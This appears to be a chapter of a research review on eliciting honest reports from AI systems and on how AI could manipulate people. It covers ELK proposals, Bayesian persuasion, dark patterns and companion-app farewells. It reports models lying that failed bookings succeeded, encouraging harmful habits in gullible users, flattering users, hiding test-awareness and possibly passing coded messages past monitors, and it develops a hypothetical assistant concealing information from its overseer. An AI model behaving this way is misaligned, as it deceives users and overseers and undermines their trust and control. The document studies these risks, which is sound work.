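Early in 2022, the Alignment Research Center, where Christiano and his colleagues developed these ideas, offered prizes for ways to train an honest reporter. It received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000 across 32 prizes and 24 honourable mentions, according to its *ELK prize results*.

Some entrants proposed to recognise a human simulator by its resemblance to a model that predicts people. Developers could train another model to predict human behaviour from the reporter's internal activity, measure how much they would have to alter the reporter before it predicted people well, or look for structural similarities between the reporter and a model that predicts people. To distinguish knowledge of people from good reporting, they could test the reporter on something an honest reporter doesn't need to know, such as how unsure people are of their own answers.

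The Center objected that a reporter could contain a scrambled human simulator. Many researchers think a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can adapt it to another task, even though it still works. If simulating a person is much simpler than translating, a scrambled simulator could still be simpler than a translator, so training might produce the simulator. These proposals received only honourable mentions.

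This objection shows only that the method could fail, not how often it would. The Center rejects any proposal for which it can describe a coherent failure, however unlikely. There is no obvious reason why ordinary training would scramble a simulator, but training that penalised any resemblance to one would reward scrambling. Developers might therefore do better to look for the resemblance without training against it. Even if they found a human simulator, they would know only that the system predicts people's beliefs, and would still need to find out whether it predicts people's objections.

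Other entrants tried to make honest reporting easier to learn than dishonest reporting. One proposal was to penalise a reporter for changing its answers sharply when the world changes only slightly. For example, in a series of thefts, a screen might slide in front of the camera twice as fast each time. Once the screen moves too quickly for the camera to catch, the simulator suddenly switches from "the diamond is gone" to "the diamond is safe", while the translator gives the same answer throughout. But the predictor may not represent small changes in the world as small changes in its own state. If it stored its knowledge as sentences, adding "not" could reverse their meaning.

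Another popular proposal was to reward the reporter when its answers help a second AI with a task such as reconstructing the predictor's internal state. Honest answers should help, but the reporter could also pass on information in code, through its choice of words or made-up answers to questions that nobody can check.

### Do trained models behave like human simulators?

Experiments on language models have since tested parts of this problem. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tried methods for getting true answers from a model without reliable labels, including training on easy questions in the hope that the model would then answer hard ones honestly. They gave Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, pairs of solutions to maths problems, one right and one wrong, and added a remark that a professor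 had given one of the two answers, chosen at random. The remark lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. For most methods, odd punctuation lowered it by less than five points, and a change of tense by less than two.

The answers leaned towards the professor's opinion, as a human simulator's would, but the prompt stated that opinion, so the model didn't have to infer it. The result shows that a model can give a person's opinion instead of the truth, but not that it was simulating anyone's reasoning.

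Researchers have also built tools that resemble reporters, using one language model to describe another's internal activity in words. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, found that on tests from earlier work, the better of two such tools did no better overall than a model that saw only the original text. With Llama 3, both scored 64%. With Ministral, the tool scored 61% and the text-only model scored 68%. When the describing model knew things that the other model didn't, it often answered from its own knowledge. Its descriptions could therefore be plausible without being translations of the other model's internal activity, although neither model was simulating a human evaluator.

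Other results are more encouraging. Anthropic's *Activation Oracles* are models that answer questions about another model's internal activity, and researchers used one to uncover a secret word that a model had learned to hint at but never say. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) uses a method much like the prize proposal about helping a second AI. One model describes an internal state in words, and another tries to rebuild the state from the description. The rebuilt states accounted for 60–80% of the variation in the originals. During checks before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so.

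Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether the descriptions captured something the model used. Partway through a couplet, they changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in a description, along with related words, and used the rebuilt states to alter the model's internal activity. The model changed its rhyme about half the time. But the descriptions also contain false details, and a description can be used to rebuild the state even if its words don't mean what they appear to mean. The researchers keep the descriptions readable by starting from ordinary summaries and penalising large departures from that style. This seems to work well enough to be useful, though it doesn't rule out the coded messages that worried the Alignment Research Center.

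Language models also seem to represent what people believe separately from what is true. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) reports an internal signal for whether people of a past era believed a claim, which was almost unrelated to the signal for whether the claim was true. The two may be less separate than they look, because the truth signal may partly track how plausible a claim sounds. If the separation holds up, overseers could look for cases where a model predicts that people will believe something it represents as false. They wouldn't need to know whether the model predicts any objection, but they would also flag people's harmless mistakes. To tell which false beliefs mattered, they would still have to work out what people would think of the truth.

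## How much must a persuader know about a person's preferences in formal models?

People act on what they want as well as what they believe, so a persuader who can predict someone's beliefs perfectly may still fail by misjudging how she will act on them. Economists study this with a model called Bayesian persuasion, named after Bayes's rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence. They can use the model to calculate how much knowing another person's preferences is worth. Kamenica and Gentzkow introduced it in *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011) with the example of a prosecutor who wants a judge to convict.

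### The prosecutor and the judge

The prosecutor and the judge both believe 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge convicts if she thinks a defendant is at least 50% likely to be guilty. The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. He decides how to investigate, including which tests to order and which witnesses to question, but the law requires him to report the full result.

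Without an investigation, the judge acquits everyone, because 30% is below her threshold. If the investigation always reveals the truth, she convicts the 30% who are guilty. The prosecutor does better with a less accurate investigation. Out of 100 defendants, it incriminates all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. Anyone it incriminates is therefore 50% likely to be guilty, which just meets her threshold, so the judge convicts all 60. She acquits the other 40, who are certainly innocent.

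The prosecutor can't win more than 60% of his cases, whatever investigation he chooses. The judge convicts only if guilt is at least 50% likely, so at least half of the people she convicts must be guilty, and only 30 of the 100 defendants are. In general, if she requires a probability of guilt *t* that is higher than 0.3, he can win at most 0.3/*t* of his cases. With a threshold of 75%, he can add only ten innocent defendants to the 30 guilty ones, so he wins at most 40%.

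The probability of guilt at which the judge convicts depends on how bad she considers convicting an innocent person compared with acquitting a guilty one. A threshold of 50% means she considers them equally bad, and a threshold of 75% means she considers the wrongful conviction three times as bad.

### What it is worth to know the threshold

Suppose the prosecutor knows that the judge's threshold is equally likely to be 50% or 75%. The table shows how often the judge convicts.

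| Investigation | Threshold of 50% | Threshold of 75% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designed for a 50% threshold | 60% | 0% | 30% |
| Designed for a 75% threshold | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Designed for her actual threshold | 60% | 40% | 50% |

A prosecutor who doesn't know the threshold should assume that the judge is strict, which wins him 40% of his cases. Kamenica and Gentzkow's method for finding the best investigation when the receiver's preferences are uncertain confirms that no more elaborate investigation would win more. Knowing the threshold would therefore raise his win rate by ten percentage points. The gain would be largest, at 13 points, if the lenient threshold were twice as likely as the strict one.

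The only thing the prosecutor needs to know about the judge's preferences is how likely guilt must be for her to convict. He doesn't need to know why she is lenient or strict. He could estimate this threshold from her past verdicts if he knew how strong the evidence was in each case, so a reaction model could give him all the information he needs about her preferences.

The model doesn't involve deception, because the judge is rational and knows how the prosecutor designed the investigation and why, and he can't distort the result. She also isn't worse off. With a threshold of 50%, she decides 70 of the 100 cases correctly, as many as if she had acquitted everyone. She would get all 100 right if he revealed the truth, but he has no reason to do that. So the model shows how much a persuader gains from knowing someone's preferences when that person knows the persuader's method.

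Deception could reduce the prosecutor's need to know the judge's threshold. If the judge believed every report, a prosecutor who was free to lie could report that every defendant was guilty and win every case, whatever her threshold. But a rational judge would learn nothing from such reports and would ignore them. Kamenica and Gentzkow proved that, with a rational receiver, a persuader who can send any message he likes never gains more than one who commits to an honest investigation. The prosecutor seems to need to know what the judge wants partly because she is hard to fool. Similarly, the purchasing assistant had little use for knowing the director's objections when it could hide everything without much risk.

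### Persuading someone whose preferences are unknown

The prosecutor in this example at least knew which thresholds were possible and how likely each was. In *Regret-Minimizing Bayesian Persuasion*, Babichenko, Talgam-Cohen and colleagues (2021) asked how well a persuader can do without knowing this. Their persuader wants a receiver to adopt something, such as a product, rather than reject it. They measure his *regret*, which is how much less likely she is to adopt it than if he had known her preferences. They assume her preferences are whichever ones make this gap largest.

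If there are two possible states of the world, such as guilt and innocence, the best scheme limits the regret to 50 percentage points. With *n* possible states, the regret is at least 1 − 2/√*n*, which is 98 points for 10,000 states. So when there are many states, a persuader who knows people's preferences could win over some of them nearly every time, while one who doesn't would almost never succeed with them.

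The proof uses a case like this one. A product comes in 10,000 versions, and a buyer doesn't know which one she would get. She finds nearly all of them slightly worse than nothing. Of the other 100 or so, one would delight her and the rest would be disastrous. A seller who knows which version she would love can promise her that she won't get a disastrous one, and the small chance of getting the version she loves then makes the gamble worth taking. A seller who doesn't know which of the 100 she would love has to guess, and he will almost certainly include a disastrous version or leave out the one that makes the offer attractive.

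Even partial knowledge of the receiver's preferences helps the persuader a great deal. If he knows only how she ranks the states, and not how much she prefers one to another, he can keep his regret to 1/*e*, or about 37 points, however many states there are. Suppose the prosecutor knows only that the judge would rather convict the guilty than the innocent. He can choose at random how many innocent defendants to incriminate and come within 37 points of what he could achieve if he knew her threshold.

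The purchasing assistant needed to know where the director's acceptance ends, but it didn't need a ranking of everything she cares about. The persuader here does moderately well with only the ranking. But the guarantee weakens when people care about several things at once. Babichenko and colleagues found that when a product has two attributes, regret can approach 100 points again, even if the persuader knows that the buyer prefers more of each. A persuader who knows that the director likes low prices and fair wages still doesn't know how much she would pay for better wages. Most real objections probably involve trade-offs of this kind.

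These results describe the worst case, in which the target's preferences make the persuader's task as hard as possible. An AI that has learned about people from human writing would start with much better guesses, because it would know, for example, that hardly anyone wants to overpay for printer paper.

### Learning from responses

A persuader who meets people repeatedly can learn from what they do. In *Online Bayesian Persuasion*, Castiglioni, Celli and colleagues (2020) studied a persuader who faces a new receiver in each round. He knows which types of people he might meet and what each type wants, but an adversary chooses their order and he doesn't know which type comes next. They proved that his average shortfall, compared with the best single scheme he could have used throughout, shrinks towards zero over time, even if he sees only what people do and never learns their types.

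Under the original guarantee, the persuader might need 32 times as many rounds of learning to halve his average shortfall. In *Optimal Rates and Efficient Algorithms for Online Bayesian Persuasion*, Bernasconi, Celli and colleagues (2023) later reduced this to about four times as many, which is the best possible rate.

Even a persuader with enough data may be unable to compute how to use it. Castiglioni and colleagues proved that when there are many possible states of the world, no fast algorithm can guarantee that he learns to persuade well, unless a widely held assumption about hard computing problems is false. The persuader can avoid this problem by asking people what they want. In *Bayesian Persuasion Meets Mechanism Design* (2022), he commits to a menu with a different way of disclosing information for each type of receiver, then asks the receiver to report her type. Bernasconi and colleagues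 showed that such reports make fast learning possible. An AI assistant can easily ask for this information, because people tell assistants what they want in order to get help.

*Online Bayesian Persuasion Without a Clue* (Bacchiocchi, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2024) removes the list of types. The persuader repeatedly faces one receiver and starts out knowing neither what she wants nor how likely she considers each state of the world. He can still learn to persuade her almost as well as if he had known both, just by watching what she does.

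The persuader does this without separating the receiver's beliefs from her preferences. Her choice depends on how likely she thinks each state is, multiplied by how much better one action would be than another in that state. The algorithm learns these products directly. For example, suppose one judge thinks 30% of defendants are guilty and convicts when she is at least 50% sure of guilt. She responds to any evidence the same way as a judge who thinks about 56% are guilty and convicts when she is at least 75% sure. The second judge is more suspicious but also minds wrongful convictions more, so a prosecutor can treat the two identically.

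In this model, the persuader could work out the receiver's preferences. He sees how often each state occurs, and the model assumes that her beliefs match those frequencies, so he could divide them out. But he doesn't need to, and relying on separate estimates would be a mistake, because even a tiny error can make him miss a response he could have got from her.

Bacchiocchi and colleagues proved that the difficulty of learning to persuade a receiver whose preferences are unknown can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions, whatever algorithm the persuader uses. In the hardest cases, the receiver does what the persuader wants only if she holds one particular belief, and he has to find that belief among exponentially many candidates, though he might know where to look if he already understood her preferences.

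Sometimes a persuader knows what a person wants but not what information she has seen. Vurankaya and Topcu (2026), in *Learning to Persuade Privately Informed Receivers*, give the example of an online marketplace whose customers also read a review site that the marketplace can't observe. The marketplace knows whether each product is good, so it can compare how customers respond to different messages about products of the same quality and work out how informative the reviews are. It eventually persuades customers nearly as well as if it had known this from the start. A purchasing assistant might similarly learn how much the director hears from other suppliers, and so what she can check, without learning anything new about what she values.

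All of these persuaders can experiment at little risk, because if a message fails, they lose only one round and can try again with someone who is no more suspicious than before. But a deceiver who experiments on the director might permanently lose her trust.

### Why behaviour does not reveal values

The persuader in Bacchiocchi and colleagues' model could recover the receiver's preferences only because she is assumed to be rational. People make systematic mistakes, so anyone inferring their values from their behaviour must decide which actions were mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour alone can't determine which ones were.

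One formal model describes a person with two components. A *reward function* assigns a number to how much she values each action in each situation. A *planner*, which includes all her biases and limitations, turns those values into behaviour. Together they produce her *policy*, which is what she would do in every situation. An observer who knows the whole policy can predict her behaviour perfectly, but many combinations of planner and reward function produce the same policy.

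Suppose the observer knows everything the charity's director would ever do. A sensible explanation might be that she wants the charity to do well but is sometimes careless with small invoices. Three strange explanations fit equally well:

- She values doing exactly what she does, and always picks the action she values most.
- She hates doing exactly what she does, and always picks the action she hates most.
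- She values nothing and follows a fixed set of habits.

The observer could also suppose the reverse of the sensible explanation, that the director wants the charity to fail but is so bad at pursuing this that she reliably helps it. Any reward function fits her behaviour if the observer chooses a suitable planner.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that Occam's razor, scientists' usual preference for simpler explanations, does not solve this problem. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation. Every explanation has to reproduce the director's behaviour, so none can be much shorter than a description of that behaviour. The three strange explanations add almost nothing to this minimum, but the sensible one adds a great deal because it must specify which of her actions are mistakes and how large each mistake is. In one experiment, for instance,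 people's willingness to pay for goods shifted with the last digits of their social security numbers. A full account of their values would have to include the size of this effect and why it seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

The claim that sensible explanations of a person's behavior are longer has been argued for but not proved, since nobody has a formal definition of "sensible". The lengths also depend somewhat on the programming language. The reversed explanation is a harder problem to avoid. It attributes exactly the opposite values to the person, but it differs from the sensible explanation only by two minus signs, so it is about equally simple in any reasonable language.

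This is a serious problem for an AI trying to help the director, because it could predict her perfectly and still serve the wrong values. An AI that is only trying to steer her can use any of the explanations or none, since they all predict the same behaviour. It could even simulate her perfectly without settling what she values.

The result distinguishes behaviour from values, but it doesn't distinguish reactions from informed objections. A complete policy, which no real AI system has, covers every situation, so it includes how the director would respond if an auditor showed her the missing quotes and what she would say after an afternoon of careful thought. But it gives an observer no reason to treat that considered answer as a better guide to her values than approvals she gave without reading what she was approving, or than something she said after an hour of flattery. The definition of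 reflective values provides a reason because it gives priority to careful deliberation with good information, although someone still has to decide what counts as careful and good.

Armstrong and Mindermann also connect their result to manipulation. A system might show people manipulative advertisements, see that they buy the product and conclude that they like it. On their definition, an agent overrides a person's reward function when it puts her in a situation where her behaviour serves that reward function badly. An observer needs some idea of what she values to recognise that this has happened, but the system showing the advertisements only needs to know that they work.

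### What people say about their values

An obvious reply is that, besides acting, people say what they care about, admit mistakes and criticise one another's choices. When a colleague says the director wanted to save money but was too tired to read the invoice, he separates her values from her errors, and most people who know her would probably agree with him.

Armstrong and Mindermann accept that people make such judgements and often agree. They conclude that people must share *normative assumptions* about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. People can't have derived these assumptions from observed behaviour alone, since behaviour fits any set of values.

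Statements don't remove the need for such assumptions, because speaking is also behaviour. If the director says she wants the cheapest supplier, an observer could still suppose that she values only making that statement. To learn anything about her values from it, he must assume she means roughly what she says. This is usually a good assumption, but Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's accounts of their own values change with the order of the questions, and that some people change their minds about which choice is rational after hearing an argument.

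Observing the person's reasoning directly could also help. In another of their examples, Alice is playing poker with Bob and calls his bet. She may want to win money, and has calculated from the cards that her hand is probably better. Or she may want Bob to win because she hopes to seduce him, and has judged from his confidence that his hand is better. An observer who could see which calculation she made could tell these cases apart, if they could work out what the parts of the calculation stood for.

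The theorem shows that we can't conclude an AI knows what people value just because it predicts their behavior well. It doesn't show that AI systems are ignorant of human values, since the text they are trained on includes millions of statements about what people want and where they went wrong. An AI could learn the assumptions behind those statements as facts about how people talk, much as it learns grammar. It could then predict that most people would call the unread invoice a mistake, without judging whether they were right.

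### Steering people towards many ends

In the models so far, the persuader wants one thing, such as a conviction or a sale. An AI that steered people towards many different ends might need to know more. The closest formal result is a theorem about agents in general. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that any agent good enough at a wide range of goals must contain a predictive model of its environment.

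Richens and colleagues model an environment as a set of states, where each action has some probability of leading from one state to another. A goal is a sequence of up to *n* steps that the agent must complete in order, or a choice between several such sequences. The agent is competent if its chance of achieving any goal is at least some fixed fraction of the best possible chance. They showed that someone who can give a competent agent goals and watch what it does can work out the environment's probabilities from the agent's choices.

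The method is to offer the agent pairs of incompatible goals. For example, an observer could let it choose between getting the director to reject at most three of the next 100 small invoices and getting her to reject more than three. A competent agent will pursue the goal it is more likely to achieve. By changing the cutoff and seeing where the agent switches goals, the observer can estimate how often she rejects small invoices. The agent's behaviour must therefore contain this information, even if nobody designed the agent to model her.

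The model has to become more accurate as the goals become longer. If an event has a probability of *P*, and the agent always does as well as possible, the error in the recovered probability is at most √(2*P*(1 − *P*)/(*n* − 1)), where *n* is the number of steps in the goal. For an event that happens half the time, this limit is about 22 percentage points with goals of 11 steps and 7 points with goals of 101 steps. The theorem also covers agents that often fail, but it guarantees the same accuracy only with longer goals. In a small simulated environment, Richens and colleagues recovered fairly accurate models even from agents that failed completely at some goals.

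The conclusion doesn't hold for agents that care only about the immediate result of their next action. Richens and colleagues proved that such an agent can act perfectly while its behaviour reveals nothing about the probabilities. A purchasing assistant that wanted only its next invoice approved might be such an agent. It would need to know what to do next, but not how likely the director was to approve.

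Applying the theorem to people takes a further inference, because it isn't about persuasion. Suppose the director counts as part of the AI's environment. If the AI could steer her through long sequences of steps towards almost any outcome, its behaviour would have to contain a good model of how she responds, not just a few tricks. This seems plausible, and it suggests that a general manipulator needs a much broader model of how people react than a manipulator that only promotes a supplier.

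However, the theorem's assumptions don't fit people well. The theorem requires that the agent can see the whole state of its environment, that the probabilities never change, and that the agent can get from any state to any other. The director's beliefs are hidden and her habits change. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the conclusion, as its title indicates, to agents that see only part of their environment, which would help with hidden beliefs. A bigger problem is that if the director finds out what the assistant has been doing, she may never trust it again, and the assistant would then have no way to return to the earlier state.

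The theorem is also weakest for rare events. Suppose each irregular invoice has a 1% chance of making the director investigate. Even with goals of 101 steps and perfect performance, the theorem guarantees only that the error is at most 1.4 percentage points, so the recovered model could put that chance at zero. An agent might therefore steer her competently towards many ends without its behaviour showing that it had learned what would make her suspicious. If it always kept her uninformed, it might never have to predict what she would object to if she knew.

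An overseer could in principle use the same method to infer from an AI's behaviour how people respond. If the AI could reach some of its goals only by telling people the truth, the overseer would also learn something about how people respond when they are informed. The overseer could then better predict what people would do, but would still need to make assumptions about which of those responses reflected their values.

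## How far can trial and error steer people without any model of their objections?

A persuader can learn what works on people without learning why, by trying many things and keeping whatever worked. Natural selection does this through mutation and survival, and reinforcement learning does it by making rewarded outputs more likely. Either process can produce behaviour that closely fits a target's weaknesses, even though no part of the process represents her mind.

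Suppose the charity's purchasing assistant randomly varies the size, wording and timing of its invoices and repeats whatever the director approved fastest. After a few hundred invoices, it might mostly send short ones on Friday afternoons. The director is tired on Fridays and would be annoyed to learn that anyone was taking advantage of this, but the assistant has stored neither fact. It has only a habit, which may be even less than a reaction model because it doesn't predict what she would do with a long invoice on a Monday.

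### Fireflies and cuckoos

Female fireflies of the genus *Photuris* eat males of another genus, *Photinus*. A *Photinus* male flashes as he flies, and a receptive female of his own species flashes back after a particular delay. A *Photuris* female copies the reply and its delay, then catches the male when he comes to her. This fits the definition of deception that Kenton and colleagues borrowed from biology, because the male responds as he would to a mate and the predator benefits from his mistake. No firefly had to work out what males want. Females whose flashes happened to attract more prey presumably left more offspring, and the copy improved over many generations.

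The common cuckoo lays its eggs in the nests of other birds, such as reed warblers. The cuckoo chick pushes out the warblers' own eggs and young, then has to get the warbler parents to bring it as much food as a whole brood needs. Warblers judge how much to bring from the area of open mouths they see and the begging calls they hear. A lone cuckoo has only one mouth, but it calls so fast that it sounds like a full nest. In the 1990s, Nicholas Davies and his colleagues put single blackbird or thrush chicks, each about the size of a cuckoo chick, into warblers' nests. The warblers brought them less food than they would bring a cuckoo, until the researchers played recordings of a cuckoo's calls beside the nest.

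Richard Dawkins and John Krebs drew a general lesson from such cases in *Animal signals: information or manipulation?* (1978). They argued that selection favours signals that get other animals to act in the signaller's interest, whether or not the signals are true, and compared signals to advertising. Many biologists had instead treated signals as a way for animals to share information to their mutual benefit. A second essay by the pair, in 1984, gave more weight to the receiver. Animals also evolve to predict one another from small cues, which Krebs and Dawkins called mind-reading, and to resist signals that harm them. Mind-reading in this sense is closer to a reaction model, because it needs no idea of a mind.

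Selection can even produce concealment. Reed warblers throw out some eggs that look unlike their own, so cuckoos whose eggs match have more surviving chicks. The matching eggs look like the work of someone who knew what makes warblers suspicious. But an informed objection requires a target who can learn all the facts and object to them, and nothing suggests that a warbler has a considered view about raising cuckoos. The animal cases therefore can't show whether selection would also get around informed objections.

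### Letters that choose their readers

People can form such objections, and most see through emails that promise a share of a Nigerian fortune. StatsChat's *Why Nigeria?* (2012) sets out the puzzle of why the senders still say they are from Nigeria. Everyone has heard of Nigerian scams, and the senders don't seem to mind lying, so they could easily claim to be from somewhere else.

Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research offered an explanation in *Why Do Nigerian Scammers Say They are From Nigeria?* (2012). Sending a million emails costs a scammer almost nothing. The expense comes from corresponding with everyone who replies, including people who will realise it is a scam and drop out without paying. Herley treats these people as the scammer's false positives, like the innocent emails that a spam filter blocks.

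A worse letter can earn a scammer more than a better one. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that each victim pays $2,000 and each reply costs the scammer $20 in time. The scammer profits only if more than one in a hundred of those who reply eventually pay.

| | Believable letter | Absurd letter |
|---|---|---|
| Replies | 10,000 | 500 |
| People who pay | 50 | 40 |
| Income | $100,000 | $80,000 |
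| Cost of replies | $200,000 | $10,000 |
| Result | $100,000 loss | $70,000 profit |

The absurd letter puts off ten victims, but also 9,490 people who would have wasted the scammer's time. Those who would have objected delete the email and the gullible reply, so the scammer doesn't have to predict who is gullible.

Herley's argument is an economic model that doesn't rest on scammers' accounts, so it holds equally well whether scammers reasoned all this out or just kept using the letters that made money. It also covers only the first email. Getting $2,000 from someone who has replied takes a conversation in which the scammer has to address that person's particular doubts. The method also needs a large supply of strangers. The purchasing assistant has only one director, and it can't send its invoices to someone else if she isn't gullible.

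### Sign-up screens and farewells

Companies that sell online can test designs on strangers. A *dark pattern* is a screen design that confuses or pressures people into choices they wouldn't otherwise make, such as a cancel button that is hard to find. A firm can show two designs to different customers and keep the one that sells more, without asking anyone how they felt about it.

Luguri and Strahilevitz (2019), in *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, measured how well dark patterns work. They told a representative sample of Americans that their enrolment in a plan against identity theft was automatic, and varied the steps for declining it. In the control group, 11.3% stayed enrolled, compared with 25.8% of people who saw mild dark patterns and 41.9% of those who saw aggressive ones. In further tests, hidden information, trick questions and obstruction worked particularly well. They also found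 that the design mattered more than the price.

The aggressive designs made people angry, while the mild ones mostly didn't. A firm that counted only sign-ups would choose the aggressive design and learn about the anger later, if at all. A firm that also counted complaints and cancellations might settle on the mild design. It would then have found a way to sell people something they didn't want without upsetting them, and without needing to know what they objected to.

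In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) found the same pattern in chatbots that people use for friendship or romance. They sent 1,200 goodbyes to six popular apps. Five of the apps responded with emotional manipulation 37% of the time on average, ranging from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, never did.

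They then ran an experiment in which 1,161 people chatted with an AI companion for 15 minutes, said goodbye and each received one of six replies. In a later experiment, 1,137 other people each read one of these replies, with the neutral one slightly reworded, and rated how likely they would be to give up the app.

| Reply to the goodbye | Average time people stayed | Average messages sent | Intention to quit (0–100) |
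|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| Hint that there is one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Pretending to grab the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| Complaint about not getting an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
| Plea that it exists only for the user | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

People kept reading after the hint out of curiosity, and some wrote back after the more forceful replies out of anger, so enjoyment wasn't why they stayed. The hint worked equally well after 5 minutes of conversation and after 15, so it doesn't seem to depend on a relationship or on anything the chatbot has learned about the user.

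The hint kept people longest and made them no keener to quit than a neutral goodbye did. An app that tried all six replies and tracked only usage and cancellations would therefore settle on the hint. People rated it as more manipulative than the neutral goodbye, so they weren't entirely fooled, but they didn't mind enough to act. The app's test would record only their inaction.

De Freitas and colleagues didn't establish where the apps' farewells came from. Developers may have asked for them, training on engagement may have favoured them, or the underlying models may have learned them from romantic fiction. The experiments show only that selection could find the most effective farewell.

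### Adversaries trained on choices

In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) trained AI "adversaries" to steer people in three simple laboratory tasks. In the first, people repeatedly chose between two squares, and some choices earned a smiley face. Before each choice, the adversary decided which squares would earn one. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the whole task, but it was trained to make people prefer one of them.

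Training the adversary directly on people would have taken too many trials. Dezfouli and colleagues therefore fitted a small neural network to the choices of 484 people who had done the task without an adversary, and trained the adversary on that network. They then tested it on 157 new people, who picked the target square 70% of the time, although both squares had the same number of rewards. The adversary tended to reward the target square when the person was about to choose it. It used up the other square's rewards when the person was unlikely to choose that square and so unlikely to see them.

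In the second task, people had to press a key when they saw a common shape and hold back when they saw a rare one. An adversary that controlled only the timing of the rare shapes raised the average number of errors from 9.5 to 11.7 out of 350. It received no information about how each person was doing.

The third task was a game of trust. In each of ten rounds, an investor got 20 units of money and could send some to a trustee. The amount tripled on the way, and the trustee could return any share of it. An adversary trained to earn as much as possible played the trustee. It returned a lot in the early rounds, then cut back sharply and returned nothing in the last. It learned this strategy from a network that predicted only how much people would invest next. Dezfouli and colleagues trained another adversary against the same kind of network to even out the two players' earnings, and it also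 succeeded.

These adversaries did have a model of people's reactions, the practice network, but it was tiny. The researchers considered networks with three to ten internal units, and nothing in them corresponded to a player's view of being steered. The model was also very specific. When an adversary trained to beat a standard learning algorithm played against the network that imitated people, the target square's share fell to 58%.

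Later work suggests that even smaller models might be enough. *Attractor Inversion*, by George, Iyer and colleagues, described people's behaviour in the first two tasks with networks of just four units. People's choices before any manipulation partly predicted how susceptible they would be (correlation −0.60). About 36% of people resisted, and they had been nearly indifferent between the options to begin with.

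A model of how people choose also seems to work better than general knowledge of psychology. *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* (Dan, Plonsky and Loewenstein, 2025) reports on a competition in which academic teams tried to bias people's choices, some using quantitative models and others using psychological principles. According to *Towards Choice Engineering* (2025), a conference summary of the results, the quantitative models worked best.

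*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025) describes a similar result with chatbots. People discussed financial decisions with an assistant that was either neutral or secretly promoting a harmful option. They shifted towards a harmful option in 28% of cases with the neutral assistant and 61% with the manipulative one. Giving the manipulative assistant an additional set of strategies didn't raise the figure, which was 60%. Knowledge of people may still be useful for manipulation, because a language model has already learned a great deal about them from human writing, and the additional strategies may have repeated what it had learned.

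### Training on users' approval

Chatbot developers increasingly want to train their models on ordinary users' reactions, such as a thumbs up or thumbs down. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what such training might do in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained to be safe, and had other language models play the users and rate its replies. Each round of training made well-rated replies more likely and badly rated ones less likely.

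They built four kinds of conversation in which bad behaviour could earn good ratings:

- A user wanted support for a harmful habit, such as drug use, and liked replies that encouraged it.
- A user wanted to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed. The user couldn't see the failure and disliked hearing about it.
- A user was undecided about trying something harmful, such as smoking, and would be in a better mood if they went ahead.
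- A user asked a political question in a way that revealed their own opinion.

Within a few rounds, the model was encouraging drug use, claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, leaving out the dangers of smoking and agreeing with extreme political views.

Most real people who ask for help with a drug habit don't want encouragement to continue it. So in conversations about harmful habits, Williams and colleagues made only 2% of the simulated users respond well to encouragement. These users had background details implying that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The trained model encouraged their harmful habits and gave nearly everyone else appropriate advice. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference between the trained model and the original.

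The targeting looks like the work of something that understands vulnerable people, but it may need only a link between a type of user and a type of reply. The results held even when the details didn't say that the user was gullible, so any cue that distinguished the two groups seems to have been enough. *Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (2026) reproduced the targeting when the model could see users' traits, and contrasted this with training in which it couldn't. In theory, preference training then suits the model to an average of all its users, so it can't save its bad behaviour for those who reward it. (Whether tailoring political messages to individuals makes them more persuasive is a separate matter.)

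To prevent the behaviour, Williams and colleagues had another AI model examine the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. In the booking conversations, the trained model stopped lying about failed bookings but learned to talk users out of booking at all, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such bad weather. The filter acted like an overseer who objects to lies, and training produced behaviour that avoided those objections. This could happen without the model predicting the objections, because lies no longer earned rewards while discouraging remarks still did. Selection can therefore produce behaviour that looks very much like selective concealment.

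All the users in this experiment were simulated, and their ratings in some conversations were quite unrealistic. But real people do seem to reward flattery. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. The researchers also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, choosing only cases where the forum had decided that the poster was. The models said the poster was not in the wrong in 51% of these cases.

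In one experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI model. Those who got a flattering version came away 25% more convinced that they had been right, and 10% less willing to make amends, than those who got an unflattering one. They also rated its replies 9% higher, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. If a developer trained a model on those ratings, the training would favour flattery even if nobody at the company wanted it.

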